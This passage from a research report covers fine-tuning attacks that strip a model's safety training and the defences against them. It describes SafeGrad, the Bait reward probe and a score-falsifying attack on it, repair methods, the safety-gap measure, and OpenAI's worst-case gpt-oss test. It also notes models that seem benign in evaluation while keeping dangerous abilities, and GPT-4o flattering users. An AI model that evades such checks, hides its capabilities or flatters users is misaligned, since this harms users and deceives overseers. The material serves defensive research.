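Mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the customer's data was harmful, but failed as that share rose. Yi and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between the gradient on the customer's data, g_task, and the gradient on the safety examples, g_safety. When the cosine between them is negative, a small gradient step on the customer's data raises the safety loss. The cosine was 0.02 with harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was.

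SafeGrad uses gradient surgery, which removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient. Whenever g_task · g_safety is negative, the trainer replaces g_task with

g′_task = g_task − (g_task · g_safety / ‖g_safety‖²) g_safety

For example, if g_task = (1, 1) and g_safety = (0, −1), their dot product is −1 and the squared length of g_safety is 1, so g′_task = (1, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, 0). This new gradient is at right angles to the safety gradient, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged. The trainer then adds the safety gradient, which gives (1, −1) if both have equal weight. A small step against this sum lowers the safety loss and, to a first approximation, leaves the customer's loss unchanged.

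This arithmetic also explains why SafeGrad's results barely changed as the harmful share grew. Suppose more harmful data turns g_task into (1, 3). If the trainer just added the two gradients, the total would be (1, 2), and a step against it would raise the safety loss. After surgery the total is still (1, −1).

With a cosine of −0.16, the surgery itself removes so little that the remaining gradient is almost 99% as long as the original. The removed part could still matter if safety depends on only a few directions in the weights, as Springer and colleagues propose. But SafeGrad also changes the safety loss, which probably accounts for some of the benefit. The new loss penalises any departure from the original model's next-token probabilities on the safety examples, instead of training the model on the words of a refusal.

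The harmful data and the safety examples came from the same collection, so the test may be easier than one using a real customer's data. The company also has to compute a second gradient at every step.

### Probing a customer's reward function

Reinforcement learning has no training answers to screen. The company could inspect the scoring program if the customer had to hand it over, but some services, such as Tinker from Thinking Machines, let customers compute the scores on their own computers. The company then sees only the requests and the scores.

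*Bait* proposes a way to test such a reward function from outside. The company first trains a separate bait model that answers harmful requests. During a customer's job it mixes a few of the bait model's answers with those of the model in training and sends them all for scoring, without revealing which are which. It then computes the reward divergence:

δ = (mean reward of the bait answers) − (mean reward of the other answers)

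If δ is zero or more, the company reverses the sign of every reward in that group. The trainer uses only the model's own answers, so the model never learns from the bait.

In the earlier example, a model refuses a harmful request three times and complies once, earning rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. With two added bait answers that each earn 1, δ = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the company changes the model's rewards to 0, 0, 0 and −1. The advantage of the compliant answer goes from +1.73 to −1.73, so the attacker's scores now train the model to refuse.

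On an ordinary task, the model in training should soon outscore the bait model, which isn't learning the task. δ is then negative, and the company leaves the rewards unchanged. At the start of training, about 75% of harmless groups triggered the alarm because neither model could do the task and every answer scored zero. These false alarms did no damage, since a reward of zero stays zero when its sign is reversed.

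The researchers tested the defence on jobs that combined harmful requests with one of three ordinary tasks. Harm in the table is a judge model's average rating, where lower is safer.

| Ordinary task | Harm, no defence | Harm, Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic card game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Simulated household tasks | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
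| Simulated online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

Average harm fell from 49.7 to about 14.5, with no overall loss of accuracy. In the card game, harm stayed at the same level as before training. The protection was less reliable on the other two tasks, where results varied by 12 to 14 points between runs. All the models were small, and the largest, with eight billion weights, reached a harm rating of only 11.2 without a defence.

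The false alarms might do more harm on a task the model can already do fairly well. The bait model would probably do it about as well, so chance would often decide the sign of δ at first, and the company would reverse rewards that carried real information. In the card game, the model's accuracy started near zero, so that experiment could not reveal the problem.

*Bait* includes a mathematical limit on how often the check misses a harmful reward function. For a single group, the probability of a miss is at most

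2 exp(−nβ² / (2C²))

where n is the number of bait answers or of other answers, whichever is smaller, β is the expected divergence and C is the highest possible reward. The main experiments used six bait answers in a group of 24. Even if every bait answer earned the maximum and every other answer earned nothing, the limit would be about 10%, and with β at 70% of C it is 46%. The check did better than that in practice, missing fewer than 10% of harmful groups. But β shrinks as a model becomes more harmful, since its own answers then score nearly as well as the bait, so the check works best before much damage has occurred.

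The researchers also tested one attack by a customer who knows about the defence and falsifies some of the scores. The attack raised the share of missed groups from about 5% to 30% but did not make the final model noticeably more harmful, because the attacker couldn't reliably identify the bait answers and the false scores also disrupted the harmful training. When each group had only one bait answer, however, the attack raised harm from 6.1 to 13.7. The defence added 3.8% to the training time and 47% to the memory needed on each GPU, mostly to keep the bait model running.

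### Repairing and testing the finished model

A company can also try to repair a model after training, whatever method damaged it. Two methods from 2024 edit the weights directly. Safe LoRA uses the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its base version to estimate which directions matter for safety. Where a customer's LoRA update departs too far from those directions, Safe LoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. Antidote looks for the weights that contribute most to harmful answers and sets them to zero.

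Later tests by Ponkshe and colleagues cast doubt on the idea behind Safe LoRA. Much of what models learned from harmful training also lay along the kind of directions Safe LoRA uses, so keeping only the part of an update that lies along them may preserve some of the harm. Antidote has a similar problem if the weights that produce harmful answers also help produce ordinary ones.

A short round of safety training may be a better way to repair accidental damage. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough, which would add little to the cost of a fine-tuning job. The same repair might not work after a deliberate attack.

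A company still needs to test the model after fine-tuning, as OpenAI and Microsoft do. Behavioural tests measure the model's answers directly, so they can catch damage from harmless data that no filter would flag. But they cover only the requests and circumstances testers thought to include. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a model can appear benign in an evaluation and still have dangerous capabilities. A company therefore has reason to keep filtering requests and answers after deployment, and to withdraw a model if problems appear.

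### The cost to honest customers

A customer's model can fail a safety test even when nothing is wrong with the training data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. The model failed OpenAI's safety tests. An earlier model had passed, but when the customer trained another with the same data and settings, it failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, so the failures were probably false alarms.

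A model close to a threshold can also fail by chance. Suppose a company blocks any model that gives unacceptable answers to more than 5% of 200 test requests. A model whose true rate is 4% would fail about 18% of the time. A larger test would reduce such failures but cost more to run.

Malicious jobs are presumably rare, so a check can flag more honest jobs than malicious ones. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, and a check catches 90% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, then 100,000 jobs produce 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. A company that banned every flagged customer would mostly ban honest ones. It could instead run a second test or repair the model, and refuse only the models that still fail. OpenAI and Microsoft tell customers which category they failed, which helps honest customers correct their data but also gives dishonest ones some information about the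 check.

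## How much danger does a model with its safety removed add?

Removing refusals makes a model answer harmful requests, but how useful those answers are still depends on the model's knowledge and skill. A weak model that complies with everything may be less dangerous than a strong one that still refuses half the time. The added danger also depends on what people can already get elsewhere. If they can download an equally capable model without safeguards for free, another one adds little danger.

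### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them. A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be hazardous to publish. They therefore estimate the capability as

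E = A × C

where A is the model's accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and C is the share of openly harmful requests that it answers. WMDP's own questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, so A mostly reflects knowledge and C mostly reflects willingness.

They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models by supervised fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and, separately, by refusal ablation. The table shows E for biology, calculated from the published values of A and C. Ablation failed on the smallest Qwen model, and they couldn't make a good ablated version of the largest Llama.

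| Model, number of weights | Accuracy as released | E as released | E after fine-tuning | E after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 57% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 66% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 82% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 85% | 0.03 | 0.68 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | – |
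| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 67% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 81% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 84% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The gap tends to widen with model size in both families. With fine-tuning, it grows from 0.32 for the smallest Llama model to 0.65 for the largest, mainly because larger models contain more knowledge, which the attack leaves intact. For Qwen, more than half of the increase between the models with 1.5 and 72 billion weights comes from the larger model refusing more before the attack. E as released falls by 0.32, while E after ablation rises by 0.22.

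A small gap can also mean that a model had few safeguards to remove. The smallest Qwen model answered 74% of the harmful biology requests as released, and fine-tuning lowered both its compliance and its accuracy, so its gap is negative. For a release decision, E after the attack is more useful than the gap. The gap shows how much of that capability a test of the released model would miss.

E overrates weak models, since one that guessed every answer and refused nothing would still score 0.25. It is also a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a model gets each one right independently with a probability equal to its WMDP accuracy. The largest Llama model would get all ten right about 20% of the time, and the smallest about 0.4%. So the difference in danger between small and large models may be much greater than the table shows.

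Fine-tuning had larger side effects than ablation. On harmless trivia questions, a judge model's rating of the eight-billion-parameter Llama's answers fell from 93% to 70% after fine-tuning, but only to 92% after ablation. Training the same model on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers also raised its compliance with harmful biology requests from roughly zero to 86%.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

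Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could and then measured its abilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Reinforcement learning cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering general ability. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

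They mainly compared against o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

In biology, training raised the scores substantially, both because the model stopped refusing and because it became more capable. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version outscored human experts. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Compared with o3, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, a leading open-weight model.

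In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The released gpt-oss never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Specialised training raised its score on professional hacking challenges only within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early. These are gaps in general skill at long tasks, which removing refusals can't fix.

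Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues' comparison with o3 may understate how much danger gpt-oss adds. In biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as a stand-in for what someone might extract from the public version by getting around its safeguards. The public can't use the non-refusing version, so a model that scores slightly below it could still give people something new. The comparison with open models overstates how much gpt-oss adds, because they didn't retrain the rival models and so underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

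Their test may also have fallen short of the worst case, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. If a better method appears later, attackers can apply it to copies of gpt-oss they already have.

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against judging releases only by marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. Suppose a developer may release any model that scores no more than five points above the best open one. Ten releases that each add four points would all pass, and open models would end up 40 points higher. A developer therefore also needs a limit on absolute risk.

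### What later open models can do

The models that OpenAI used for comparison are now far behind newer ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from November 2025.

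Its successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete software exploits on its own, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but other evidence supports their claim about ability. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

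*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons, and that a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. The company also said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. But people who run a downloaded model can switch off any screening or monitoring outside it and train away the refusals.

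Removing safety training may add little to the danger these models pose in cybersecurity, because refusals barely limit them. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. Most of the danger would then come from releasing a capable model.

### How long a capability stays behind a provider's checks

A provider's checks on its own model limit access to a capability only until an open-weight model matches it. If a company launches a capability on 1 January and an open model matches it on 1 May, the checks limit access for about four months. Removing the open model's refusals adds only minutes or hours to that period. A safeguard that took a month to remove would extend it to five months, which is one practical benefit tamper resistance could have.

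Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score for general ability and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI has calculated an average lag since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. For cybersecurity, measurements come from AISI's tests and another Epoch index, which Barry used in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

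| Ability | Open-weight model | Months or days behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General | Average for the leading open models | 4 months | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October 2026 |

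The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. For those first 64 days, the matching closed model's general ability was available only behind a provider's checks. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

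The lag also varies with the kind of ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out, so Kimi's lag was longer in this test than on Raschka's general measure. None of these figures measures help with biological weapons.

Defenders can use the delay to prepare. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models with similar abilities became widely available, according to Fasano and colleagues. However, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and Lee's experiment shows that an open model can exploit the time before installation too.

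### The record of misuse

The best-documented harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that found language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, but the existence of these models doesn't show how much harm people have done with them.

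Models without safeguards are easy to find. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The site later took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. But this count measures supply rather than harmful use, and some people presumably download such models for fiction, for security research or because the original refused harmless requests.

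Misuse of an open model is not by itself evidence that removing its safety training caused harm, because the model might have complied with the request even with that training intact. Closed models can be misused too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a report in September 2026 that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work.

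Little serious harm from language models with their safety training removed has been publicly documented. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, for example, predicts how a first major attack might happen. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that little harm has occurred, because nobody can monitor what people do with private copies. To connect a crime to the removal of safety training, an investigator would have to identify the model, show that someone had altered it, and show that the original would have refused.

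Some defenders of open models have begun to reconsider the risk. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) takes up the question after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which he describes as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like a sign that the system is working. The disclosures are evidence about AI and cybersecurity in general, and they don't show what part altered open models played.

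### Whether to release the weights

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully provide. AISI points out that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own task and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Casper and colleagues add that open models spread power more widely and let outsiders do safety research, as DeepSeek's R1 did. Much of the research on attacks and defences required access to weights.

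Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) defends open release with examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa use phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model together with its data and training code. These examples are strong reasons to allow open models in general, but weaker reasons to release the weights of a model that can attack computer networks, because a much less capable model can do work such as diagnosing cassava disease.

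For the most capable models, the argument for release depends more on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. If comparable tools are already available, withholding another model denies honest users its benefits and hardly hinders attackers. GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders secure their systems, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. But the marginal-risk argument is weakest for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability, because no comparable open model exists yet.

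The strongest reason for caution is that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. A developer who waits can still release the model later if it turns out to be safe. Waiting has a downside too, because honest users go without the model in the meantime.

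Casper and colleagues suggest staged deployment, in which a developer gives people partial access before publishing the weights. This lets the developer see unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Staged deployment can't reveal everything people will do once they can retrain the model, so it complements a worst-case test.

### What tests and rules require

Three other developers disclosed less than OpenAI did. Meta said publicly that it had assessed chemical, biological and nuclear risks for its Llama models but did not report its methods or results, Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025. Alibaba reported low compliance with harmful requests for Qwen2.5, apparently without trying to remove the safeguards. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. Testing only the released model can be very misleading. In the table above, the largest Llama answered 3% of harmful biology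 requests before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards.

The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to do and document adversarial testing, even if they publish the weights, but it doesn't prescribe a fine-tuning test. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists fine-tuning attacks among the pressures safeguards should withstand. Independent researchers have broken most of the defences they tested, so a developer of a highly capable open model would find it hard to meet that standard through refusal training. The developer would need evidence that the model is safe enough to release without its refusals.
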